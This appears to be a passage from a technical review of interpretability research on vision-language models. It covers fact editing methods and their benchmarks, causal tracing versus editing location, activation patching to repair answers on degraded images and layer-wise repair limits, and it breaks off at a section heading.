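Basu and colleagues set λ to 0.01. If k has length 1, the edit moves the output for "building" 1/1.01, or 99%, of the way to z*. The edit also changes the output for any other input with key k′, adding the full shift from the old "building" output to z*, scaled by (k · k′)/1.01. The added change is 5% of the full shift when k · k′ is 0.05, and 89% when it is 0.9.

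The edit could also cause wrong answers about other buildings. If someone shows the edited model a picture of the Eiffel Tower and asks the same question, the key again comes from the word "building". The edit is in layer 2, where little information from the picture may have reached that word, so the two keys could be similar and the model might answer "Seattle" again.

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. Editing raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when they rephrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. When they inserted facts about rare landmarks, the average probability was 0.83, or 0.79 for rephrased questions, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. MultEdit did better than two baselines, ordinary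 fine-tuning of all layers and fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could move.

These are good results for the questions asked, but Basu and colleagues did not test other photographs of the same building. Their unrelated questions came from general-knowledge and film datasets, so the results also don't show whether the edit changes answers about other buildings.

### What a good edit has to pass

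Researchers now use a wider set of tests. Reliability and generality measure whether the edit works where it should, and locality measures whether it leaves other answers unchanged. Portability measures whether the model can use the new fact to answer a related question.

| Test | Example after correcting the Space Needle's city |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The original photograph and question give "Seattle" |
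| Text generality | A rephrased question gives "Seattle" |
| Image generality | Another photograph of the Space Needle gives "Seattle" |
| Text locality | An unrelated question without an image gets the same answer as before |
| Image locality | An unrelated question about another image gets the same answer as before |
| Portability | "Which state is this building in?" gives "Washington" |

Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on recent models in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, using VLKEB, a benchmark for editing facts in VLMs. They did not include MultEdit. The table shows three of the methods they compared. Fine-tuning changed one late layer in Gemma 3 and three in InternVL3.5. MEND trains a separate network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted weight update. LDKE, Gu and colleagues' own method, adds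 a classifier that switches on the edited weights only for inputs resembling the edit.

| Model and method | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% | 33.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MEND | 97.6% | 96.9% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 90.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, LDKE | 96.8% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 45.2% |
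| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 87.0% | 18.3% | 1.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MEND | 96.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 92.2% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, LDKE | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 18.6% |

Fine-tuning always taught the model the new answer, but it also changed most answers to unrelated questions about images. The other two methods largely avoided that, but even the best portability score was below 50%. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found portability of only 7 to 28% across the methods and models it tested. An edited model can give the new answer to many versions of the question without being able to reason from it.

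Locality scores can also be high because the test questions are easy. On a second benchmark, Gu and colleagues asked unrelated questions about the same image used for the edit. With MEND, InternVL3.5 kept 96% of its answers to unrelated text questions but only 20% of its answers to these image questions. LDKE kept 24%, despite its classifier. Testing MultEdit on other buildings would be similarly demanding.

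### Does tracing show where to edit?

Basu and colleagues present MultEdit's success as validation of their causal map. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already given a strong reason to doubt this kind of argument. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, and then edited the fact at each of those layers with ROME, a method that also rewrites one MLP matrix. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

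rewrite score = [p(new answer, after) − p(new answer, before)] / [1 − p(new answer, before)]

Edits did not work better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

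The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when they trained the model to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses, which has little practical value.

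Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. If so, tracing would correctly show where a fact passes through the network without showing the best place to change it. They still credit tracing with helping identify the last token of the subject as an important position, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the location was right. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, another text-only model. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, and a simple steering edit worked much better at those heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 randomly chosen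 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. MultEdit also optimises its value vector, so its success at layer 2 is weak evidence that LLaVA stores facts there.

### Replies to the challenge

One reply is that researchers had traced the wrong thing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing effects on the final output is a poor guide to where to edit. In three text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, editing the components selected this way often worked no better than updating the whole model. They then looked for the MLPs that add a fact to the subject's representation, before later components extract it as an answer. For facts about athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose sharply. For other facts, they used path patching to find MLPs that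 feed the components responsible for extraction. Edits confined to these MLPs held up better when Guo and colleagues changed the question to multiple choice or tried to train the old answer back in. This is reasonable evidence that localisation can help, although finding the right MLPs took considerable manual analysis.

Another option is to edit every fact at the same layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used text prompts to edit facts at every layer of three language models and found that one fixed layer usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. In the hardest cases, the layer selected by tracing did much worse than the best layer. On biographical text in Gemma 3 12B, rewrite accuracy was 0.93 with the best layer for each fact, 0.85 with the best fixed layer, and 0.68 with the layer selected by tracing. Tracing still beat random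 layers, so it provides some guidance when averaged over many facts.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can also change with the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. How closely average tracing results match editing success also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream.

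### The missing test on vision-language models

No published study appears to have repeated Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact test on a VLM's answers about images. Basu and colleagues came close when they compared edits at different depths. Edits to early layers worked best, which agrees with their map, but edits to middle and late layers also worked to a lesser extent. They chose layer 2 because it gave the best editing results among the early layers, so they relied on trial edits as well as tracing.

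Gu and colleagues provide the nearest recent comparison. They used the same type of editor on three selections of layers: the last three, those with the highest tracing effects, and those chosen separately for each fact by their own shortcut. The shortcut measures the probability of the new answer before and after each MLP, much as the logit lens does.

| Layers edited | Reliability | Generality | Related questions about the image | Unrelated questions about the image |
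|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8% | 93.1% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| Selected by tracing | 95.2% | 93.3% | 75.0% | 17.4% |
| Selected by the shortcut | 96.0% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

Tracing scored 4.1 points higher on related questions but 2.4 points lower on unrelated ones. There was no comparison with random layers or other fixed layers, so the gain may only mean that the last three layers are a poor choice. Gu and colleagues label this model Gemma 3, but the first row is identical to their InternVL3.5 result for MEND, so the model was probably InternVL3.5.

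The shortcut considers only the second half of the network, which excludes the layers that Basu and colleagues identified. Gu and colleagues justify this with tracing by Li, Ye and colleagues, which examined whether an object was present rather than facts about it. To settle the matter, an experimenter would need to trace and edit the same facts at every layer of one VLM, and include in the scores both portability and questions about similar images.

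### One fact or a systematic error

Even a perfect edit of this kind corrects only one fact. If a model places the Space Needle in Chicago, the experimenter can write the correct city into the weights. But if a model reports chairs that aren't there in hundreds of unrelated rooms, there is no single wrong fact to replace, because the right answer depends on the picture. Correcting every known mistake would not fix the error in new photographs.

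Making many separate edits is also difficult. Gu and colleagues report that LDKE's reliability, generality and portability fell to near zero after ten edits in a row. They explain that its editor learned to modify the original weights, and each edit moves the model further from them. LiveEdit, which stores its edits in small separate modules and sends relevant inputs to them, remained stable after 100 edits. This makes it useful for maintaining a list of facts, but someone still has to add each correction to the list.

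Correcting a systematic error requires changing something closer to a rule than a single fact. The preference training that reduced spatial lexical bias did this by varying both the scene and the right answer. Rules may be harder to locate than facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in text-only models and found that different forms of the same rule depended on different layers. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances had theirs in layers 13 to 15. The study edits both groups of layers because changing how a model states a rule may not change how it applies the rule.

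## Degraded images and the layer after which repair fails

Patching suits errors on blurred, noisy or dark photographs better than most errors, because the undamaged original is a closely matched donor that leads to the right answer. Bhutani and colleagues used pairs of clean and degraded photographs to find where in seven models activations from the clean photograph could still correct an answer. Early in the network, patching a few well-chosen image tokens was often enough to correct it. Beyond a layer that varied from model to model, patching every image token had almost no effect.

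These are oracle patches, which take their states from the undegraded photograph. When Bhutani and colleagues instead took the states from a degraded photograph that software had cleaned up, patching corrected no more errors than giving the model the cleaned photograph as input.

Their main tests use 591 four-option questions about 149 images from MMBench and 900 two-option questions about photographs from GQA. For each model and type of damage, they looked for the mildest of four strong settings that lowered accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. They then kept the images the model got right when clean and wrong when degraded. On MMBench, this left 61 to 85 images per model across blur, noise and low light.

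### Choosing which tokens to restore

In one of their illustrations, the right answer is "two", but the model outputs "one" when it receives a degraded copy of the photograph. Suppose the model is LLaVA-1.5, and let h(i) be the state of image token i at one stage, such as the output of the vision encoder. For a chosen set of tokens S, the patch is:

h̃(i) = clean h(i) if token i is in S, otherwise degraded h(i)

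The patch counts as a repair if the output becomes "two". To decide which tokens to restore first, Bhutani and colleagues rank them by attribution patching:

r(i) = [clean h(i) − degraded h(i)] · ∇ log p("two"), with the gradient taken at degraded h(i)

The bracket is the change the patch would make to the token's state. The gradient measures how fast the log-probability of "two" rises as each number in that state increases. In an invented example with two numbers per state, the change is (0.4, −0.2) and the gradient is (3, 1). The score is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so restoring this token should raise the log-probability of "two" by about 1.

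The experimenter restores the top-ranked token, then the top 4, the top 16 and so on, and notes when "two" returns. Repeating this for every image gives R(k), the share of errors that k tokens repair. The summary measure is the number of tokens needed for half of the full effect:

k50 = smallest k for which R(k) / R(all tokens) ≥ 0.5

Bhutani and colleagues estimate k50 by interpolating between the values of k they tested. If 4 tokens achieved 20% of the full effect and 16 tokens achieved 52%, k50 would be 4 + 12 × 30/32, or about 15. The table gives k50 for the five models in this experiment. Ranking tokens by gradient size is an alternative that ignores how much each token changed. The random figure is the median of ten random orders.

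| Model and stage | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by gradient size | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, encoder | 14.6 | 25.3 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, encoder | 12.2 | 11.1 | 150.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, encoder | 13.4 | 45.2 | 199.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, encoder | 22.6 | 14.8 | 89.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, connector | 11.2 | 28.9 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, connector | 3.6 | 9.8 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, connector | 3.5 | 9.2 | 29.4 |
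| Qwen3.5-9B, connector | 5.4 | 9.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B, early backbone layer | 22.2 | 37.4 | 53.1 |

In the encoders, 12 to 23 ranked tokens achieve half of the full repair, while random orders need four to fifteen times as many. The numbers are much smaller at the connector, mostly because the connectors of the two Qwen models and InternVL3.5 combine four neighbouring pieces of the image into one token. InternVL3.5's 3.5 connector tokens therefore cover about as much of the image as 14 tokens in its encoder.

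Half of the full repair is still a small share of all cases. Across five types of damage, restoring every token in the four encoder models repaired 13.7 to 19.7% of all image-damage combinations, while restoring the top 16 tokens repaired 3.6 to 8.1%. The total includes combinations where the damage had caused no error.

The ranking formula is an approximation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between attribution scores and the true effects of patching connections inside a language model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error in text-only models to the layers after the patch, which respond nonlinearly to changes. The leading term of this error grows with the square of the change, so the scores could be less reliable for heavy blur than for light blur.

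This doesn't undermine k50, because Bhutani and colleagues pasted in the ranked tokens and checked the answers. A poor ranking would only make k50 larger than necessary, and ranking by gradient size does need fewer tokens in the encoders of both Qwen models.

In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) also pasted clean states into runs on noisy images, in three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They needed about a third of all the encoder's tokens to recover half of the lost accuracy, and concluded that no small part of the representation carries the damage. The way they chose tokens may explain why this differs from Bhutani and colleagues' result. They chose them at random, or by the size or variability of their clean states, and random orders needed 22% of LLaVA's tokens in Bhutani and colleagues'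 experiment, which is not far from a third. Small sufficient sets do seem to exist, but finding them took a ranking that uses the clean states and the answer the model gave on the clean image, and someone with only the degraded photograph has neither.

### Where restoring the image stops working

Bhutani and colleagues then restored all the image tokens at once, at one layer of the language backbone at a time. In the example, pasting the clean tokens in at an early layer changes "one" back to "two", but the same patch at a late layer leaves "one" in place. With R_img(ℓ) as the share of errors repaired at layer ℓ, they define:

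S(ℓ) = R_img(ℓ) / R_img(connector)

repair limit = first ℓ for which S(ℓ) < 0.5

Suppose the patch repairs every error at the connector, 70% at layer 8 and 20% at layer 12. By linear interpolation, the share of errors repaired falls to 50% two-fifths of the way from layer 8 to layer 12, so the repair limit is 9.6. A decimal limit is therefore an estimate from neighbouring layers, and many repairs can still succeed just beyond it.

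The next table gives the limits on MMBench from a sweep of every layer near the crossing. It also gives the text crossing, the layer where restoring everything after the image (the question, the options and the answer cue) first repairs more than half of the errors.

| Model | Backbone layers | Text crossing | Repair limit | Gap | Repair limit as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 31% |
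| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 48% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 4.4 | 55% |

The image tokens still hold their information at the layer after which repair fails. In the five models Bhutani and colleagues studied, probes on the image tokens of degraded photographs kept 79 to 89% of their accuracy on clean ones, even at the deepest layer tested. But by the layer after which repair fails, attention heads have already moved the relevant information to the text positions, and later layers barely use the image tokens.

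Repair may work until a later layer in Gemma because Gemma has no vision encoder. Its image tokens enter the backbone almost unprocessed, and Bhutani and colleagues suggest that the backbone's first layers do some of the processing an encoder would otherwise do. They present this as a hypothesis because Gemma is the only model in the study without an encoder.

The limit matters little in practice for a patch that restores everything, because such a patch works best at the very start of the backbone. It matters more for edits in the middle of the network. After the limit, an edit to the image tokens alone will probably do little, but one that also changes the text positions could still work.

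### Why the text takes over

By contrast, restoring the text positions works better in later layers than in early ones. At the first layer tested, it repaired only 1 to 3% of errors, because those positions contained almost no information from the image yet. In later layers, the clean text states contain information from the clean photograph, so patching them in can restore the answer "two" even though the image tokens are still degraded. In the last layers, this amounts to copying the answer from the clean run, because the text block includes the last token, which the model uses to predict its answer.

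The obvious companion test reverses the direction and pastes degraded image tokens into the clean run, to see whether the clean ones are still necessary. But this turns out to be the same experiment as restoring the text. The sequence has three parts: the prefix P before the image, the image tokens I and the text tokens T after it. Writing c for clean and d for degraded, the two patches give:

- degraded image tokens pasted into the clean run: [P, I(d), T(c)]
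- clean text tokens pasted into the degraded run: [P, I(d), T(c)]

The prefix comes before the image, so it is the same in both runs. The later layers therefore receive identical input in both cases and must produce the same answer. Reporting both results as separate evidence would count one experiment twice.

Bhutani and colleagues call the layers between the text crossing and the repair limit the redundancy band. In this band, which runs from about layer 22 to layer 26 in Gemma, clean image tokens repair more than half of the errors, and so do clean text tokens. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so either set must be enough for some photographs. The band would not exist if every photograph switched abruptly from depending on its image tokens to depending on its text tokens.

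They also cut the connection between text and image directly with attention knockout, a method that *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) adapted from text-only models. In a clean run, they stopped all text positions from attending to the image tokens from a given layer onwards. They then looked for the starting layer at which half of the answers that depended on the image survived.

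| Model and benchmark | Attention cutoff | Repair limit | Text crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 10.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MMBench | 12.9 | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMBench | 22.3 | 26.4 | 22.0 |

Bhutani and colleagues compare the cutoff with the repair limit and find one large discrepancy, in Gemma on MMBench. They treat it as inconclusive because it was clear for two of the three types of damage but uncertain for the third. It disappeared on GQA. However, the cutoff is more naturally compared with the text crossing, because an answer survives the knockout if enough image information has already reached the text positions, which is the condition that text restoration tests. In Gemma, the cutoff and the text crossing differ by only 0.2 layers, so the MMBench discrepancy is probably the redundancy band measured in another way.

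### Predicting the limit from clean images

Finding the repair limit takes pairs of clean and degraded images. Bhutani and colleagues also tried to predict it from clean images alone. At layer ℓ of a clean run, they replaced the image tokens with those of a plain gray picture and recorded ρ(ℓ), the share of right answers that stayed right. Some answers survive even when the gray tokens go in at layer 0, so they subtract that share:

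B(ℓ) = [ρ(ℓ) − ρ(0)] / [1 − ρ(0)]

gray crossing = first ℓ for which B(ℓ) ≥ 0.5

LLaVA-1.5 kept 36% of its right answers on MMBench with gray tokens from layer 0. Its gray crossing, the layer where it keeps 68% (halfway between 36% and 100%), is layer 9.25.

The repair limit usually comes somewhat later than the gray crossing. The predicted limit for a model is its gray crossing plus the average lag in the other six models, measured as a share of network depth. For LLaVA, the others' lag averages 10.4% of depth, or 3.3 of its 32 layers, so the prediction is 9.25 + 3.3 = 12.6. The measured limits averaged 9.5 in this experiment, which tested only eight layers per model.

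| Held-out model | Gray crossing | Predicted limit | Measured limit | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.3 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.8 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14.4 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.0 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 3.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 7.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 11.3 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

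The gray crossing predicts a model's limit with an average error of 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 layers for a baseline that assumes every model's limit falls at the same relative depth. It did better than the baseline for all seven models. Without Gemma, the average errors are 1.19 and 2.30 layers. Seven models is a very small sample, however. When Bhutani and colleagues left out one model at a time to estimate the uncertainty, the interval for the improvement ran from 0.05 to 4.18 layers, which barely excludes zero.

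Much of the precision comes from interpolation. The tested layers on either side of Gemma's limit are 24 and 36, and the interpolation assumes a straight line between them. When Bhutani and colleagues instead used the first tested layer where the curve fell below 50%, the error rose to 3.44 layers, compared with 4.64 for the baseline.

On GQA, the prediction has an error of 1.53 layers and the baseline 3.08, but this result depends on the 50% threshold. At a 25% threshold, the prediction is slightly worse than the baseline, with an error of 4.01 layers against 3.86. If the lower threshold applies to both curves, it moves the gray crossing earlier and the repair limit later, so the prediction depends more on the average lag. GQA is also poorly suited to measuring the gray crossing. With gray tokens from layer 0, Qwen3.5 kept 81% of its right answers, so its curve depends on the remaining 19%.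 Gemma kept only 4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, perhaps because the gray tokens often stopped it from naming an option.

The method probably works because it is nearly the same test as text restoration. Both insert uninformative image tokens beside clean text and test whether the text is enough. If so, the gray crossing measures where the text becomes sufficient, without needing degraded images, and the lag is roughly the width of the redundancy band.

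### Other kinds of damage and other prompts

The repair limit hardly depended on the type of damage. Within each model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench and 1.10 on GQA. Six of the models had similar limits on the two benchmarks, while Gemma's was about four layers later on MMBench than on GQA. Bhutani and colleagues had adjusted the damage to lower each model's accuracy by a similar amount, so they can't say whether much milder or harsher damage would move the limit.

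All of this damage was synthetic. Real dark photographs have no matching clean version, so Bhutani and colleagues could only run the gray-image test on them, using 543 images from the ExDark collection. The crossing came about 2.3 to 2.6 layers earlier than on the clean benchmark images. This could mean that the text starts to dominate at an earlier layer when photographs are really dark, but the ExDark test also used a different task, which could explain the difference.

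The wording of the prompt may matter more than the damage to the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, swapped states between pairs of different images, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about spatial relations, the information reached the answer through the text, as in the left-right experiments. But when the model was asked to name an object without a list of options, patching the image tokens worked throughout the network, and patching the text before the last position had no effect at any layer. Information about the object evidently went directly from the image tokens to the last token. When the prompt listed possible answers, the text positions also carried the information.

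Bhutani and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, where the prompt always includes the options. When the model has to name objects in open answers, the last layer at which repair works could be much later than their figures suggest. For spatial relations, that layer might change little, because the information went through the text with either type of prompt.

### Repair without the clean photograph

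The cheapest repair to try without the clean photograph is a fixed edit that undoes the typical effect of the damage. Piórczyński and colleagues tested one that shifts and rescales each number x in an image token's state so that its mean μ and standard deviation σ match those on clean images:

corrected x = μ(clean) + [σ(clean) / σ(corrupted)] × [x − μ(corrupted)]

Suppose an activation averages 2 on clean images with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 on foggy ones with a standard deviation of 2. The edit then changes a value of 7 to 2 + ½ × (7 − 5) = 3. It estimates the averages for corrupted images from the incoming images, without labels.

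The evaluation used 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, under 15 types of image corruption. Corruption lowered the three models' accuracy by 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 points, and the best version of the edit recovered 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 points. A simpler version lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 1.7 points. The gain was larger for low contrast, averaging 5.7 points.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving each token at one layer towards its own clean state raised accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and moving the tokens all the way restored the accuracy on clean images, so the location wasn't the obstacle. Repair is difficult because the corruption changes each token differently. Its effects on different images point in nearly unrelated directions, and most of the change varies even between tokens of the same image, so an average correction removes very little of it. Piórczyński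 and colleagues also trained a small network on matched pairs of clean and corrupted tokens, which no user would have. The network processed one token at a time and recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy. They conclude that undoing the damage requires information from the rest of the image.

Photo-restoration software has that information. Bhutani and colleagues used Restormer, a network that removes noise from a picture without seeing the original, and tested it on errors that patching from the clean donor could repair at the connector. They gave the models the denoised pictures directly, and separately patched the states from those pictures into runs on the noisy ones. The table gives the number of errors each method corrected, calculated from the reported percentages.

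| Model | Errors tested | Cleaned picture as input | Its states patched at the connector | Patched before the repair limit | Patched after the repair limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 26 (56.5%) | 26 (56.5%) | 18 (layer 8) | 0 (layer 12) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67 | 47 (70.1%) | 47 (70.1%) | 46 (layer 10) | 6 (layer 18) |

The rates for direct input and for the connector patch had to match, because replacing every image token at the connector is equivalent to giving the model the cleaned picture. Patching therefore had no advantage over direct input, and in LLaVA, patching at layer 8 instead lost 8 of the 26 repairs. The test confirms that the limit also holds for imperfect donors. Bhutani and colleagues describe it as a consistency check and don't claim that knowing the limit improves restoration.

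Even the success of the cleaned pictures is hard to judge from these numbers, because the test covers only errors that a perfect donor could correct. It leaves out questions that the models already answered correctly from the noisy pictures, where cleaning might have introduced errors. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured overall accuracy with other restoration software. On questions about text in photographs, noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 77.9 to 65.5, and restoration raised it to 69.3, recovering less than a third of the loss. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 58.2 to 56.5 with noise, and then to 56.1 after restoration.

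A patch that restored only some of the tokens could still outperform the cleaned picture, but only where leaving the other tokens noisy was better than cleaning them, for instance because the software had smoothed away a detail needed to answer the question. The ranking formula would work without an oracle if the cleaned picture supplied both the states and the target answer.

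## Errors that patching did not repair

The undamaged photograph was a good donor for repairing errors on blurred or noisy images because it led the model to the right answer. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang tried to correct errors on ordinary photographs, using donors that led to the same wrong word the model had given. The patches corrected almost none of these errors. Zhang concludes that the models often have the right answer in their middle layers but don't use it. The choice of donors explains the failure at least as well.

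### The right answer in the middle layers

Zhang analysed 200 errors from each of three models on POPE's adversarial questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Zhang used the logit lens to read each model's provisional answer at the last token in a window of middle layers, and counted an error as "encoded" if the true answer ranked first in at least one of those layers. Each patch replaced the whole residual-stream state at one layer and one position.

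| Model | Layers in the window | Errors with the true answer first at some layer | Errors corrected at the best layer and position | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–24 of 32 | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10–21 of 28 | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6–26 of 28 | 68.5% | 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

The percentages in the third column are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model whose provisional answer switches between "yes" and "no" will rank the correct answer first somewhere in a window of 12 to 21 layers, whichever answer is correct. Zhang does not report how often the wrong answer ranked first in the same window when the final answer was right.

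The patching result is close to zero, but the upper ends of the intervals are all above 5%, Zhang's threshold for a real effect.

### Why these donors could hardly succeed

Zhang chose donors whose correct answer differed from the recipient's, so that a repair could not come from copying the donor's answer. On a yes/no question, this means the donor's correct answer is always the same as the recipient's wrong answer.

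Suppose the recipient image shows a dining room with a chair, and LLaVA wrongly answers "no" when asked whether there is a chair. The donor image could show a street without a bus, and LLaVA correctly answers "no" when asked whether there is a bus. The effect of pasting the donor's last-token state into the recipient's run depends on what that state contains.

| Content of the donor's state | Expected answer about the chair |
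|---|---|
| The finished answer "no" | "no" |
| Evidence that the object is absent | "no" |
| The question about a bus | "no", because the dining room has no bus either |
| A general tendency to answer from the picture | "yes", if the later layers can still find the chair |

Only the last possibility leads to a correction. The patch would remove any influence the middle layers' "yes" had on the answer, because it overwrites their state with one from a "no" run. The model should therefore keep answering "no" whether or not it uses the signal, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

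Two of the three patched positions add little. The first token comes before the image and can't attend to anything after it, so its state is the same in every run with the same opening, and patching it changes nothing. The last image token is only one of 576 in LLaVA, and the patching window starts at layer 12, after the repair limit of about layer 10 that Bhutani and colleagues measured.

The remaining position is the last token, where patches can work with other donors. When Lietzow and colleagues swapped last-token states between two questions about the same picture, half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed at layers inside Zhang's window. Ma and colleagues corrected wrong answers with states from correct runs on the same image. These results show that answers can be sensitive to patches at the last token. But because the donor runs led to different answers from the recipient runs, the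 results don't show that the model would use its own middle-layer signal.

Replacing a state with one from an unrelated photograph rarely corrected an answer, so disturbing the state was not enough by itself. This result is also weak evidence against a general fault at the last token that a state from any correct run would repair. But a run that correctly answers "no" may not have processed the image properly, because a model that answers "no" too readily will be right whenever the object is absent.

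Other studies use designs that could have produced a clearer answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) runs the same prompt repeatedly and patches in both directions between a correct run and a wrong one. Its controls use a correct run from another prompt and a second wrong run from the same prompt. On a yes/no question, the second control would resemble Zhang's main experiment, because donor and recipient would both lead to the same wrong word.

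*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of language models, also patches in both directions. It counts a changed answer only if the two permitted answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30, which excludes patches that simply break the output. In Zhang's setting, the reverse experiment would paste the street's state into runs where LLaVA correctly answered "yes". If the answer changed to "no" from some layer onwards, that would show that the last-token state at that layer affects the answer.

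### The one head that changed answers

Zhang also patched individual attention heads, but the account of the Qwen experiment is inconsistent. The paper describes 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, which would take 21 × 3 × 32 × 50 = 100,800 runs, but it reports only 12,600. The window for Qwen also contains 12 layers, not 21. Testing four heads per layer instead of 32 would give exactly 12,600 runs, so Zhang may have left most of the heads untested, which could affect the result. The main text reports no corrected answers, while the appendix mentions one location with 1 correction in 50, a difference that would hardly matter.

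In InternVL3-8B, patching the output of head 2 in layer 20 at the last token corrected 13 of 50 errors, and then 16 of 50 in a new sample. The second result makes it unlikely that the head stood out by chance among the hundreds tested. Zhang ran four controls on the new sample.

| Patch | Errors corrected, of 50 | p-value against the donor's state in head 2, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's state, head 2 of layer 20 | 16 (32%) | |
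| Random noise of equal magnitude, same head | 7 (14%) | 0.056 |
| Zeros, same head | 5 (10%) | 0.013 |
| Donor's state, head 3 of layer 20 | 0 | below 0.0001 |
| Donor's state, head 2 of layer 19 | 3 (6%) | 0.0017 |

In the borderline comparison with noise, Zhang treats the two rows as separate samples, although they appear to use the same 50 pairs. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.004 if the donor's state corrected every error that noise corrected, and about 0.09 if no error was corrected by both. Zhang does not report how many errors both corrected.

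The head's function is also unclear. It places 96% of its attention on its own position and 0.3% on the image tokens. When Zhang decoded its output with the model's output layer, "yes" and "no" were never among the top five words in 50 cases. Replacing the head's output with noise or zeros also worked in some cases, so part of the benefit may have come from removing its usual output. Setting the head to zero would be a simple fixed edit, but Zhang did not test how many correct answers it would make wrong.

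### Three classes of error

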